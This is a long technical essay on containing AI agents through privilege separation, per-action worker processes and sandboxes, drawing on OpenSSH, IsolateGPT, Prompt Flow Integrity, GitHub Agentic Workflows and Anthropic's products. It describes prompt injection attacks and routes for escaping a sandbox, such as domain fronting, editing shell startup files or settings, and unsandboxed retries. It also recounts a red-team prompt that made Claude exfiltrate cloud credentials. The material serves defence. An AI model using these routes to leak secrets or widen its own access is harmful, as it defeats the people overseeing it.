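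Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism also favors a small executor with a few handlers over several programs and the connections between them. This advantage shrinks as the service grows. If a developer adds a payment key to the process that runs the calculator, unit converter and exchange-rate tool, all three gain access to the company's money, even though their code is unchanged.

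## Running actions in separate processes

If each of the operations agent's four handlers runs in its own process with its own credential, code that takes over the ticket handler no longer gets the deployment key too. Programmers split network services this way long before agents existed, and the standard example is OpenSSH, the remote-login program.

### OpenSSH's monitor

OpenSSH's server has to process data from users before it has verified who they are. In older versions, the process that did this ran as the superuser, the account with full control of the machine, so a single bug could give an attacker the same control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split that process in two.

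For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child to handle all the network traffic. The child runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty folder that it can't write to. It has to send the monitor a request for anything that requires privilege. For example, the server proves its identity by signing a digest of the opening messages with a private key. The child sends the digest and the monitor returns the signature, so the key never enters the child's memory. The monitor also checks passwords and returns only whether the login succeeded.

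The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds. At first, the child may request only the key exchange parameters and the signature, once each. It must then submit a user name before it can try to authenticate the user. If the child sends a request that isn't on the current list, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with only the user's permissions.

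About a third of OpenSSH's code, including libraries, still runs with privilege. Provos and colleagues therefore estimate that two thirds of new bugs would give an attacker no extra privileges, if bugs are spread evenly through the code. Actual bugs are better evidence than this estimate. Privilege separation would have contained three earlier security flaws, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also contained two flaws that came to light after they built it. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

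### One process for one action

The operations agent can use the same arrangement for its handlers. A small supervisor starts a worker process for each approved action and stops it afterwards. For an email, the steps might look like this:

```
refuse unless the executor's policy admits the call

worker = start(email_handler,
               account = "email-worker", environment = {},
               open_files = none, folder = new empty folder,
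               network = mail provider only,
               limits = 30 seconds, 256 MB)

the worker gets the email key from the vault
send the worker {to, subject, body}
reply = read at most 1 KB from the worker
reject the reply unless it is {status, message_id} with valid values

kill the worker and every process it started
delete its folder
```

The worker runs under a separate account and starts with an empty environment and no open files, so it cannot read or inherit what belongs to other handlers. The vault gives the email key only to the email worker's account, so the supervisor never holds it.

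The request contains only named fields of fixed types. The worker doesn't receive the ticket, the conversation or the other handlers' results. The supervisor has to treat the reply as untrusted, because an attacker who controls the worker also controls its reply. A badly formed reply could exploit a bug in the supervisor's parser, just as a compromised OpenSSH child could attack its monitor. Provos and colleagues therefore recommend carefully auditing the interface between the child and the monitor. When the action ends, the supervisor has to kill any programs the worker started, or an attacker's program could keep running.

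This changes the limit on what an attacker can do. In the shared service, code inside handler j had the union of every handler's authority. In a separate process it has only A_j, the authority of its own handler. However, its reply still goes to the model, which may follow text in it and request other actions. Let E(L) be all the effects that requests on the allowlist can cause. The worst case is then

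A_j ∪ E(L).

Running actions in separate processes lets the allowlist limit the damage from an attacker who gets inside one of them, which it couldn't do when the actions shared a process. An attacker in the ticket worker can read tickets and may be able to trick the model into emailing a ticket's contacts, but can't use the email key to write to anyone else. This limit depends on the processes staying isolated from each other and having different credentials.

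A single action may need two processes. The ticket handler downloads tickets, which requires a credential, and opens attachments from strangers, which doesn't. The company could let one process download the attachment and pass it to another with no credential or network access. A malformed attachment could then take over only the second process, which has nothing to steal except the attachment.

### Vertical and horizontal separation

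*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways to divide an agent. Vertical separation creates levels of authority, for example by putting the model that plans tool calls above a component that reads untrusted data. Horizontal separation creates parts of equal rank with access to different resources, such as one for email and one for file storage. Running each handler in its own process is horizontal separation, while OpenSSH's division into a monitor and a child process is vertical.

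*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents a vertical design, in which two agents have different levels of permission. A trusted agent plans the work and holds an access token with the user's full permissions, while an untrusted agent has a token that allows little or nothing. When a tool returns untrusted text, such as a web page, the system stores it and shows the trusted agent only a label. If the trusted agent needs the date of a conference from that page, it sends the label and the expected format to the untrusted agent, which reads the page. The answer also comes back as a label.

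The trusted agent can put a label into an email without seeing the text it stands for. Before the system replaces the label with the text and sends the email, it warns the user that untrusted data is about to enter a privileged operation. The trusted agent can read untrusted text as an instruction only if the user approves.

The operations agent would benefit from both a vertical and a horizontal split. A vertical split can keep text planted in a ticket away from the model that requests deployments. But if the handlers still share a process, a compromised mail library can read the deployment key without involving any model. A horizontal split prevents the library from reading the key, but the planted text can still reach the planner.

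Of the six open-source agents examined in the survey, only two, OpenHands and Nanobrowser, had at least partial privilege separation. According to the survey, dividing an agent makes it less useful, and where to divide it is an open problem.

### A fresh process or a lasting one

The supervisor can start a new worker for every call or keep one worker per tool for all its calls. A new worker starts with clean memory. If a malicious attachment takes over a worker, the attacker loses control when the supervisor kills that worker, and the next customer's attachment goes to a new one. Starting a new worker each time also protects against ordinary bugs caused by settings or temporary files left over from earlier calls.

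A tool's worker process responds faster if it keeps running between requests, and it can keep its database connection open. But if an attack on it succeeds, the attacker's code can read every later request to that tool, perhaps for months. As a compromise, a company can replace workers after each task, or whenever the agent switches to another customer. OpenSSH uses separate processes for each connection, so one client's data never passes through the process that serves another.

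Killing a process doesn't remove what it has written to a shared settings file or the agent's long-term memory. Short-lived processes therefore need storage that is deleted when they end, or at least storage where one action can't change what other actions read.

### IsolateGPT

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies horizontal separation to an assistant that uses apps from different developers. The separation is meant to stop a malicious app from controlling other apps or stealing their data, and to contain a harmless app that has read malicious text.

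One system has a central hub and runs each app in a separate process, called a spoke. The user talks to the hub, which decides which apps a request needs. Each spoke has its own memory and its own instance of the language model, and the apps can't see each other's descriptions or conversations. The operating system restricts each spoke's system calls, memory use and processor time, and an app can make network requests only to its own domain.

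Suppose a user asks the assistant to email John a report from her cloud drive. The hub selects the email app to handle the request, with the drive app as a likely helper. It starts the email spoke and gives it the request and any data it needs, with the user's permission. The email spoke's model determines that it needs to fetch a file, so the spoke requests that function from the hub. The hub replies with the required message format and a temporary identifier that doesn't reveal the other app's name. The email spoke sends its request in this format, and the hub passes it to the drive spoke. The drive spoke returns the file by the same route.

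Ordinary code, rather than a model, carries messages between the hub and the spokes and discards any that don't fit the format. Free text can fit the format and still contain an instruction, so the user has to consent when a spoke first asks for another app's function, when it sends the actual request, and when the answer comes back. If the request wasn't part of the hub's original plan, the dialog includes a warning. Users can grant permission once, for a session or permanently, but not permanently for an irreversible action such as sending an email.

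Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version that had the same features but ran every app in one shared environment. They used 1,054 attacks from an existing test suite and added 544 to cover theft of data from the assistant's memory. In the shared version, 20.2% of the 1,598 attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission dialog, each with a warning.

The first figure counts attacks that achieved their goal, while the second counts attacks that got far enough to need the user's permission. If users refused every request that came with a warning, none of the attacks behind those requests would succeed, but as many as 7.6% of all the attacks might if users approved every one. Wu and colleagues didn't test how people respond, and their instructions for repeating the case studies assume that users refuse. That may be optimistic, since most of the testers in Anthropic's study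 approved a clearly dangerous command, although the prompts they saw had no such warning.

Most of the attacks failed even in the shared version, because the model didn't follow the planted instructions. The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models resist many of these attacks better, so both figures would probably be lower today. Isolation also helps when nobody is attacking. In one example, a user gave a medical app details of her heart surgery, and the shared version later passed them to an app that was booking her flight. IsolateGPT asked for permission before sharing them. When the user refused, she had to enter a name and email address again for the booking, because the apps were kept apart.

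The isolated version was about as capable as the shared one. On tasks where apps had to work together, both gave the right final answer 95% of the time.

### Later tests of IsolateGPT

Kim, Choi and Lee built their own version of IsolateGPT and tested it with GPT-4o, and their results look much worse. At least one attack succeeded in 72% of AgentDojo tasks and 84% of a smaller set of shell tasks, compared with 81% and 100% without any defence. Their version raised only four alerts across all 97 AgentDojo tasks.

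This was a different test with a wider definition of an attack. Kim and colleagues counted attacks that stay within one app, which Wu and colleagues had explicitly excluded. An example is a malicious email that makes the email app forward other messages. They also counted false information that reaches the user's answer or a privileged action. Kim and colleagues had a competing design, and no attacks succeeded against it in the same test, provided that users refuse when it warns them. Even so, the results show that a boundary between apps achieves little when an attacker needs only one of them. In the shell tasks, the same tool could read both the attacker's files and the user's private ones.

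*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates attacks on IsolateGPT, which relies on apps' descriptions on the assumption that an app store has reviewed them. The paper shows that a malicious description could manipulate the hub's planner. In other attacks, the output of a malicious app disrupted a task and took over the part of the hub that manages the task's execution. The app stayed in its own process throughout, and the attacks worked because the hub accepted its text and acted on it.

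Their own system makes an abstract plan from the user's request before it considers any app's description. It then matches installed apps to the steps, checks where data would flow, and runs the plan without letting an app's output change it. The design adds vertical separation to horizontal separation. It suits tasks the system can plan in advance but is harder to apply when the next step depends on an app's output.

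### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub described in 2026, run coding agents automatically in response to events in a software project. An agent might write a missing test or reply to a bug report while nobody is watching. The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service where by default all the parts of a job share one virtual machine and can read the same secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains how the company separated the agent from those secrets.

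The agent runs in its own container, which holds no credentials. A firewall in a second container limits the agent's internet access to an allowlist. The agent reaches its language model through a proxy that holds the model provider's token and adds it to each request. It reaches outside tools through a gateway that starts the tool servers and alone has access to their credentials. An agent that follows a planted instruction to search its whole environment therefore won't find the tokens.

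GitHub also separates reading from writing. The agent can read the project while it works, but any issue, comment or code change it proposes goes into a buffer. Once the agent has finished, a separate stage checks the buffered changes. It removes any type of change the workflow's author didn't allow, enforces limits such as a maximum of three code proposals per run, and strips out secrets and unwanted links. The remaining changes can take effect only after these checks. This works for an agent that can hand in all its work at the end. The operations agent could draft emails in the same way, but it couldn't send one and wait for the customer's answer within the same run.

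Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools that are already on the virtual machine, and copying them all into the container would duplicate existing work. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent read the machine's entire file system, except for selected paths that it covers with empty folders. The agent can't write to the original files. But because this is a denylist of paths, the agent could still read a secret in a place that nobody thought to cover.

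The design gives the agent's container little authority, but the containers share one virtual machine. A diagram in GitHub's article shows the gateway connected to that machine's Docker socket. A program with full access to the socket can usually control the machine, because it can start new containers with any files and permissions it chooses. The gateway therefore needs much more protection than the agent does. GitHub describes the design in detail but gives no results from attacks on it.

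### Harm through the permitted interface

Isolation limits how a process can affect others, but it doesn't check the requests that pass between them. An attacker who controls OpenSSH's child process can't copy the signing key, but can still request the one signature that the monitor allows at that stage. If a ticket leads the operations agent to request the wrong deployment and the request passes every check, the isolated deployment worker will carry it out.

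A valid request can also contain a planted instruction in its text. The supervisor can check that a summary is a string of fewer than 2,000 characters, but this check doesn't detect instructions. If the ticket worker returns a summary containing one, the instruction reaches the planner in an approved field. Dates, numbers and choices from a fixed list are much safer because they leave little room for instructions, but they can still be false. A compromised worker could return the wrong contract date in the correct format, and the agent would send it to the customer.

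Designers can therefore reduce this risk by replacing free text with narrower types wherever the task allows. When text has to remain free, Prompt Flow Integrity uses labels to keep it away from the planner, but the trusted agent then can't reason about its content directly. With GPT-4o, Prompt Flow Integrity's agents completed 62% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 81% for an unprotected agent. An analysis across four models traced about three quarters of the failures to agents that misused the labels or asked the untrusted agent badly formed questions. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes and so complete more tasks.

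### A common account or kernel

Separate processes can still act through one outside account. Suppose the ticket, database and email workers each have a different token, but all three tokens belong to the same cloud administrator. An attacker who steals any of them can do everything the administrator can. The company has to create an identity with limited permissions for each worker at the outside service, and some services don't support this. Prompt Flow Integrity relies on services such as Google Drive that can restrict a token to certain files or operations.

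A shared account can also let one worker disrupt another without stealing anything. If all the workers share an account with a daily request limit, a faulty ticket worker can use up the limit and stop the agent from sending email.

Processes on one machine also share its kernel, which enforces the boundaries between them. Provos and colleagues assume that the kernel's interface is secure. Some flaws in it would let an attacker in the unprivileged child escape and take over the monitor. Containers have the same weakness because they run on their host's kernel. In GitHub's design, such a flaw could expose the tokens in the proxy and the gateway to an attacker in the agent's container.

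Filters on system calls, such as those in IsolateGPT, reduce how much of the kernel is open to attack. For stronger isolation, a company can run an action in a microVM, a small virtual machine that has its own kernel and few virtual devices. An attacker then has to break out through the software that runs the virtual machines. A microVM makes most sense for actions that run unknown code, while a worker that only sends fixed requests to a mail provider is less likely to need one. A boundary around the whole agent doesn't separate the actions inside it, so they can still share authority.

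### When the broker gathers everything again

A broker can perform operations with a worker's credential without giving the worker the credential itself. But if one broker holds the keys for all the workers, an attacker who takes it over gains their combined authority, as in the shared service.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes running the model in a process that has no access to files, the network or a shell, and can only send action requests to a separate engine. The engine checks each request with fixed rules, a trained classifier and, for uncertain cases, another language model or a person. It then carries out the approved actions with full access to the host machine.

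Fokou tested the engine by submitting harmful actions directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the model. It blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks in its default configuration and all of them in its strictest one. These are one researcher's results on his own system, and they cover only attacks that arrive as proposed actions, because the threat model treats the engine as trusted. Although a vertical split protects the engine from the model, it doesn't protect the tools from one another. They all run on the engine's side of the boundary, so a flaw in one tool's code could expose everything the engine can reach.

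The company can avoid this by running a separate broker for each important credential. The deployment broker would accept a request to install an approved build, but it would have no function that returns the key or runs an arbitrary command. It would also have to contain little code, which is hard to achieve. OpenSSH's monitor, for example, has only 900 lines of its own but depends on thousands more, mostly for authentication and cryptography.

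A broker can also gather data. IsolateGPT's hub records the user's conversations with every app because it needs them to plan later requests. The spokes can't read this record freely, but a fault in the hub could reveal all of it. Keeping less history would reduce the exposure, though users would have to repeat themselves more often.

### What separation costs

Splitting a program into separate processes can add very little running time. OpenSSH logins took 0.777 seconds with privilege separation and 0.775 without it on a laptop of the time, a difference within the measurement error. The two processes exchange only small messages, so copying data between them takes little time. To split OpenSSH, the programmers changed about 950 of the existing 44,000 lines and wrote about 3,000 new ones. They also had to tidy several internal interfaces, which they say made the code easier to audit.

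IsolateGPT was slower, and its headline figure hides large differences between tasks. The extra time was under 30% for 75.73% of the 103 test requests, but 62 of those requests used one app or none. The average times show where the delay occurred:

| Type of request | Number | Shared version | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
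| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Nearly all the extra time came from additional planning by the models and from fetching stored information. When a request used several apps, these took about 34 of the 35 extra seconds. Everything else, including starting the processes, took roughly 0.8 seconds, even though the test started every spoke from scratch. The tests granted each permission automatically, so the times don't include time for a person to read a dialog. On a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

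Prompt Flow Integrity also calls a model more often than an ordinary agent does, so it took 63% longer on AgentDojo and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. On the shell tasks, it took more than three times as long. A company that separates only its handlers and keeps one model for planning avoids most of this extra time and token use.

The remaining overhead depends on how strong a boundary the company wants. An ordinary process needs the least preparation, and several copies of a program can share some of their memory. If a handler is written in a language such as Python, its process also has to start an interpreter and load libraries, which can take longer than creating the process. A container needs a separate file system and network, but it shares the host's kernel. A microVM has to boot its own kernel and reserve memory for it. The supervisor can avoid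 much of the delay by starting a few workers in advance, but these use memory while they wait.

Starting a fresh process for each email is probably fast enough for the operations agent, because the model takes far longer to write the message than the supervisor takes to start a worker. If the agent runs a program that calls the database handler thousands of times in a loop, the short delays would add up, and one worker for the whole task would be more practical. But if each tool had a lasting worker, an agent with forty tools would keep forty processes in memory, although most tasks use only a few of them.

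The company also has to maintain an account, a credential and a message format for each worker, and update all of them when a handler changes. To diagnose a failed email, developers may have to check separate logs for the executor, the supervisor, the vault and the worker. If they respond to a difficult fault by giving every worker the same broad credential, they lose most of the protection even though the processes are still separate.

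## Sandboxes around the whole agent

The company could avoid much of this upkeep by leaving its four handlers in one process and putting the whole agent in a single sandbox. The sandbox would protect the machine from the agent, but not the agent's actions from each other.

Suppose the operations agent runs in a virtual machine on an engineer's laptop, and a malformed attachment lets an attacker take over its ticket handler. The attacker's code can't open the engineer's private documents or install software on the laptop. It can still read the deployment key, which is in the same process, and use it, because the virtual machine has to allow connections to the production servers for the agent to deploy software.

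Let H be everything the agent's process could do without a sandbox, and let B be everything the sandbox permits. An attacker in the process then gets H ∩ B instead of H. For all four actions to work, B has to include U, the combined authority that the handlers and the executor need. H already includes U, so

U ⊆ H ∩ B ⊆ H.

Even a perfectly fitted sandbox leaves the attacker with U, because it removes only the authority that none of the actions needs. On a laptop, the authority it removes can still be most of H, since the agent starts with its user's access to files and accounts.

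gVisor, an open-source sandbox for untrusted code, has the same limit. According to its documentation, an attacker who exploits a program in the sandbox keeps whatever access the operator gave that sandbox, so different customers' work should run in different sandboxes.

### File rules and proxies around shell commands

Anthropic uses a different kind of boundary in each of its three main agent products. Claude Code, which runs on a developer's own machine, has the lightest one, a sandbox around shell commands that is off by default. When the sandbox is on, the operating system restricts each command and any program the command starts, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The restrictions apply when a program tries to open a file, so the wording of the command makes no difference. If a test runner tries to delete a file outside the project, the deletion fails even though "run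 the tests" was on the allowlist.

On Linux, the kernel gives a sandboxed command a private view of the network with no outside connection. The command can reach outside hosts only through a proxy, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to enforce the domain allowlist. Programs that can't use a proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect.

By default, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory and a temporary folder, and can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. bubblewrap is a toolkit for building sandboxes, and its documentation warns that the protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it. The proxy by default relies on the host name a program gives and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code could exploit this through domain fronting, in which a program names an allowed host to the proxy and a different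 one inside the encrypted request.

The sandboxed program also shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let an attacker escape, as with separate worker processes.

### A second kernel for the sandbox

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, can also write code and run it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Ordinary containers pass a program's system calls to the host's kernel, but gVisor intercepts them and sends them to the Sentry, an ordinary program that replaces much of the Linux kernel. Its developers wrote it in Go, which rules out many memory errors.

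When code in the container requests its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host's kernel. For operations that do need the host, the Sentry never forwards the original call, but makes its own request from a short list that the host's kernel allows. A separate process, the Gofer, manages the container's files and supplies them to the Sentry. To escape, an attacker would have to break both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

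gVisor's *Security Model* explains that a sandboxed program can still do most of what it could do in an ordinary container, including changing the files mapped into it and making network connections. It adds that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture", since an attacker may not need to escape if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network. In claude.ai, the container has no access to the user's computer, and its files last only for the session. Anthropic's main concern there is to protect its own servers and to keep customers apart.

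How much gVisor slows an agent depends on the work. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, pure computation runs at about normal speed and simple system calls take about twice as long. Programs that constantly open and close files can be 10 to 200 times slower, which would matter more for an agent that builds large software projects than for one that analyzes a single spreadsheet.

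### Virtual machines

Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine on the user's desktop to run shell commands and the code Claude writes. The virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) isolates it with help from the processor. Anthropic cautions that this isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the hypervisor and the code that imitates hardware devices can have flaws too. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, reduces that risk by leaving out most of the imitated devices. It can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

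In its first version, Cowork's virtual machine could reach the folder the user selected, a configuration folder and the domains on a network allowlist. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. The virtual machine receives only a session token with fewer rights, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms in this design. Two of them don't rely on the virtual machine's kernel for enforcement, so they would still hold if an attacker had full control inside the virtual machine.

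The three products also differ in how much they rely on the user. A developer can usually judge a shell command, but an office worker often can't, so Anthropic wanted a boundary for Cowork that doesn't depend on such judgments. It compares the products roughly as follows:

| Product | Delay from the boundary | Must the user judge shell commands? | Where damage can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Starting a container | No | A container on Anthropic's servers |
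| Claude Code | Very little | Yes | The local workspace |
| Claude Cowork | Starting a virtual machine | No | The folder the user shares |

The last column describes damage by code that stays inside the boundary. It doesn't include data sent to a permitted domain or changes the agent can make through a connected outside service.

### Why files and the network both need limits

If Claude Code restricted file access but not network access, a command could read the developer's SSH keys, which log her in to other machines, and send them anywhere. Blocking reads of the keys would help, but the project's files would still be exposed because the agent has to read them.

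If the sandbox restricted the network but not files, a command could add a line to the developer's shell startup file, and her next terminal session would run that line outside the sandbox. The command could also edit Claude Code's settings to give the next command more permissions. Either way, an attacker could use permission to write files to gain unrestricted network access.

For this reason, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to certain files even in otherwise writable folders. These include Claude Code's own settings, the project's shell startup files and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Users can't exempt individual paths from this protection and can lift it only by turning off file isolation completely. Anthropic advises doing that only for work the user trusts not to widen its own access.

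Even with both limits, a command that needs a credential could leak it through an approved domain, as the user's files left through Anthropic's own API in the Cowork case. Claude Code can mask the credential by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value only in requests to chosen hosts. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it to log in elsewhere. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the substitution, and this is still an experimental setting.

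Masking hides the credential but still lets sandboxed code use it at the chosen host. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement for Claude Code's cloud version, in which a proxy limits the operation as well as the destination. Git runs inside the sandbox and logs in to the proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks what Git is trying to do, including whether it is pushing to the configured branch, and only then adds the real GitHub token.

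### What runs outside the shell sandbox

Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run outside the shell sandbox. The sandbox's lists of blocked folders and allowed domains therefore don't apply to these tools, and permission rules govern them instead.

Local tool servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access, so a malicious one could read the user's keys even if every shell command were confined. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session, run outside the sandbox with the same access. Subagents, the helpers to which Claude Code gives parts of a task, share one process and one sandbox configuration with the main session, so no boundary separates them from it or from each other.

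Shell commands themselves can leave the sandbox in three ways:

- A user can exclude a program that doesn't work inside it, such as Docker. The program then runs with the user's full access.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again without one. Depending on the mode, a person or a classifier decides, or the retry runs without review. An existing allow rule for the command also approves the retry, which is the kind of link between permission and containment that Li criticized in *ParseGap*.
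- If the sandbox can't start, because a required package is missing for instance, Claude Code by default runs commands without it.

Administrators can turn off the retry and make Claude Code exit when the sandbox isn't available. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, a separate package that applies the same operating-system restrictions to an entire program. This puts the file tools, local tool servers and hooks inside the boundary too, but they all share it, so a malicious tool server can use whatever the sandbox lets the rest of the agent use.

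### A boundary with no one to grant exceptions

In Claude Code, a process running outside the sandbox with the user's full access decides whether to sandbox each command. If text planted by an attacker or a tired user's approval leads it to run a command unsandboxed, the operating system doesn't enforce the sandbox's limits on that command.

Cowork originally had no such process. The harness ran inside the virtual machine along with everything it started. Claude could ask for an exception, but no component had the authority to grant one. An attacker trying to get out would have had to find a flaw in the boundary or misuse something it already permitted, rather than persuade a person or program to lift it.

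This design was unreliable because Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness to the host, so Claude can now respond and help diagnose the fault. It also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, an update could break them, and some needed to reach programs on the host.

Anthropic says the first change had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. Other operations, however, now depend on a different control. According to Anthropic's support pages, in Cowork sessions on a user's device, the desktop application itself reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages, subject to its own permission system. A flaw in that system could expose files that the original virtual machine couldn't access. This risk should be taken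 seriously because Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters it used have been dependable, while the component that failed was a proxy its engineers had written themselves.

### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Prompts fall because Claude Code can approve a command automatically when the sandbox will contain it. The figure measures how often the software interrupts people, not how many attacks the sandbox stops or how much damage it prevents, since a sandbox that permitted everything could remove every prompt without protecting anything.

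Fewer prompts may still improve security indirectly, since people in Anthropic's later study refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. But the announcement doesn't report whether users judged the remaining prompts any better. Tests like the one in *ParseGap* give better evidence that sandboxes contain harm. In that test, a read-only sandbox allowed no lasting file changes in 55 attempts.

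### A harmful prompt from a trusted user

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tried to steal credentials by emailing a colleague what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt described routine setup work, but one step asked Claude to read the file that holds the login keys for Amazon's cloud service, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it 25 times, and the credentials left the machine in 24 of those runs.

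These were repetitions of one prompt, so the result doesn't show how often employees fall for such emails or how often other prompts would work. It does show that Claude's training gave almost no protection against this prompt. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes would probably not flag them. Asking the employee for approval might have helped if they had noticed the outside address, but they had already agreed to run the task for a colleague.

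Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked. An agent that can't read the credentials file can't send its contents, whatever the user asks. If the network blocks the outside address, the contents stay on the machine even if the agent has read them.

Claude Code's sandbox wouldn't fully meet either condition with its default settings, because sandboxed commands can read credential files and a user who is asked about a new domain can approve it. A company that wants to stop this attack has to block both shell commands and the built-in reading tool from reading the file, and deny unlisted domains without asking the user. Even then, an attacker could try to send the file through a listed domain, so the company shouldn't rely on the network limit alone.

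The harmful prompt nearly caused a second problem when the researchers shared it on the company's Slack, which some internal agents read. Somebody pointed this out, and the researchers added a marker string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Lost visibility

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. This software can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the boundary that isolates Claude from the host also blocks monitoring from the host. All the agent's work looks like the activity of one hypervisor process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If the operations agent ran in such a machine, the company might not learn that the agent had copied the customer database until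 the data had gone.

### Set-up failures

Virtual machines also need support from the hardware and the operating system. In *virtualization*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Bruner (2026) reports that Claude's workspace wouldn't start on a Windows computer because hardware virtualization was disabled in the firmware. Lighter sandboxes have requirements too. Claude Code's doesn't run on native Windows, and recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular Linux system, block bubblewrap until an administrator adds a security profile.

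A sandbox that fails to start can be worse than an obvious fault, because the agent may carry on working without it. Zed is a code editor with its own agent. Its *Sandboxing* documentation says that if bubblewrap isn't available on Linux, Zed may run the command unsandboxed and show a warning in the tool's output. That warning may go unread when the agent is working unattended.

A sandbox can also start normally and still have the wrong limits. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes evaluations from that year in which agents reached real systems because misconfigured test environments gave them internet access. Anthropic's documentation suggests trying a few forbidden operations to confirm that the sandbox blocks them. This takes little time and would catch many such mistakes.

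### Damage inside the workspace

The agent needs to change files in its workspace, so the sandbox lets it delete or corrupt them too. Cowork offers three settings for a shared folder: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The third prevents the agent from deleting a contract but not from overwriting its text. Backups outside the sandbox are a better remedy. An agent can also write to a separate layer over the original files, which lets a person inspect the changes before accepting them.

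Changes an agent makes in the workspace can later cause harm outside it. Zed's documentation gives the example of an agent that adds a malicious script to a project's build file. The sandbox permits the edit because the file is in the project. When the developer next builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with her full access. Some editors run parts of a project's code automatically to analyze it, so the script may run even if she doesn't start a build.

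The protected-file lists in Claude Code's sandbox and sandbox runtime block some of these routes, but they can't cover every file that another program might execute. On Linux, the sandbox runtime builds its list when it starts, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent creates during the session. Anthropic advises users to review writable folders after unattended runs. For the operations agent, this review has to happen before anyone deploys what the agent wrote, because the production servers would run it outside the agent's sandbox.

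## Weighing the controls against one another

The operations agent can do harm if its model makes a mistake, a planted instruction misleads the model, a user asks for something harmful, or an attacker takes over a handler's code. No single control deals with all four. The table below applies to an allowlist that covers arguments as well as tool names, isolation that gives each handler its own process and credential but keeps one model for planning, and an outer sandbox that surrounds the whole agent, with its credentials inside.

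| Cause of harm | Allowlist | Approval | Isolation between actions | Outer sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Stops unlisted calls; leaves wrong but permitted calls alone | Reduces it, if the reviewer notices | Leaves it alone | Stops damage outside the boundary; leaves permitted actions alone |
| Prompt injection | Stops unlisted actions and recipients; leaves misuse of permitted ones alone | Reduces it, if the reviewer notices | Leaves it alone while one model plans everything | Stops access to other files and hosts; leaves approved destinations open |
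| Harmful request from a user | Stops what exceeds the user's rights; leaves the rest alone | Reduces it only if somebody else approves | Leaves it alone | Stops damage outside the boundary, whoever asked |
| Compromised handler | Leaves it alone in a shared service | Leaves it alone in a shared service | Reduces it to one handler's authority | Protects the machine outside; leaves the shared credentials exposed |

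The table's allowlist column is accurate only if the system checks whether each call should be allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent has and authorizing a particular use of one. If a company checks only the names and formats in each call, its allowlist stops far less than the table suggests.

Approval and isolation protect against almost opposite sets of threats. Approval applies only to requests, and code inside a compromised process can act without making one. Separating processes doesn't stop a misled model from asking the deployment worker to do its normal job. But isolation also makes allowlists and approval useful against a compromised handler, because an attacker who controls only the ticket worker has to go through the model to get a deployment.

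If the employee who makes a harmful request also approves it, approval adds no protection. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, addresses this by giving each user a role. Ordinary users can chat with the agent but can't change its shared settings, and only administrators can approve or delegate high-privilege actions. Before the model starts work, the user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available.

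Only the outer sandbox, of the four controls, helps against every cause, but it never prevents misuse of what the agent needs for its job. Goel notes that a sandbox alone can't prevent prompt injection. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that a sandboxed agent with secrets and internet access can still leak those secrets.

### Expected losses with invented numbers

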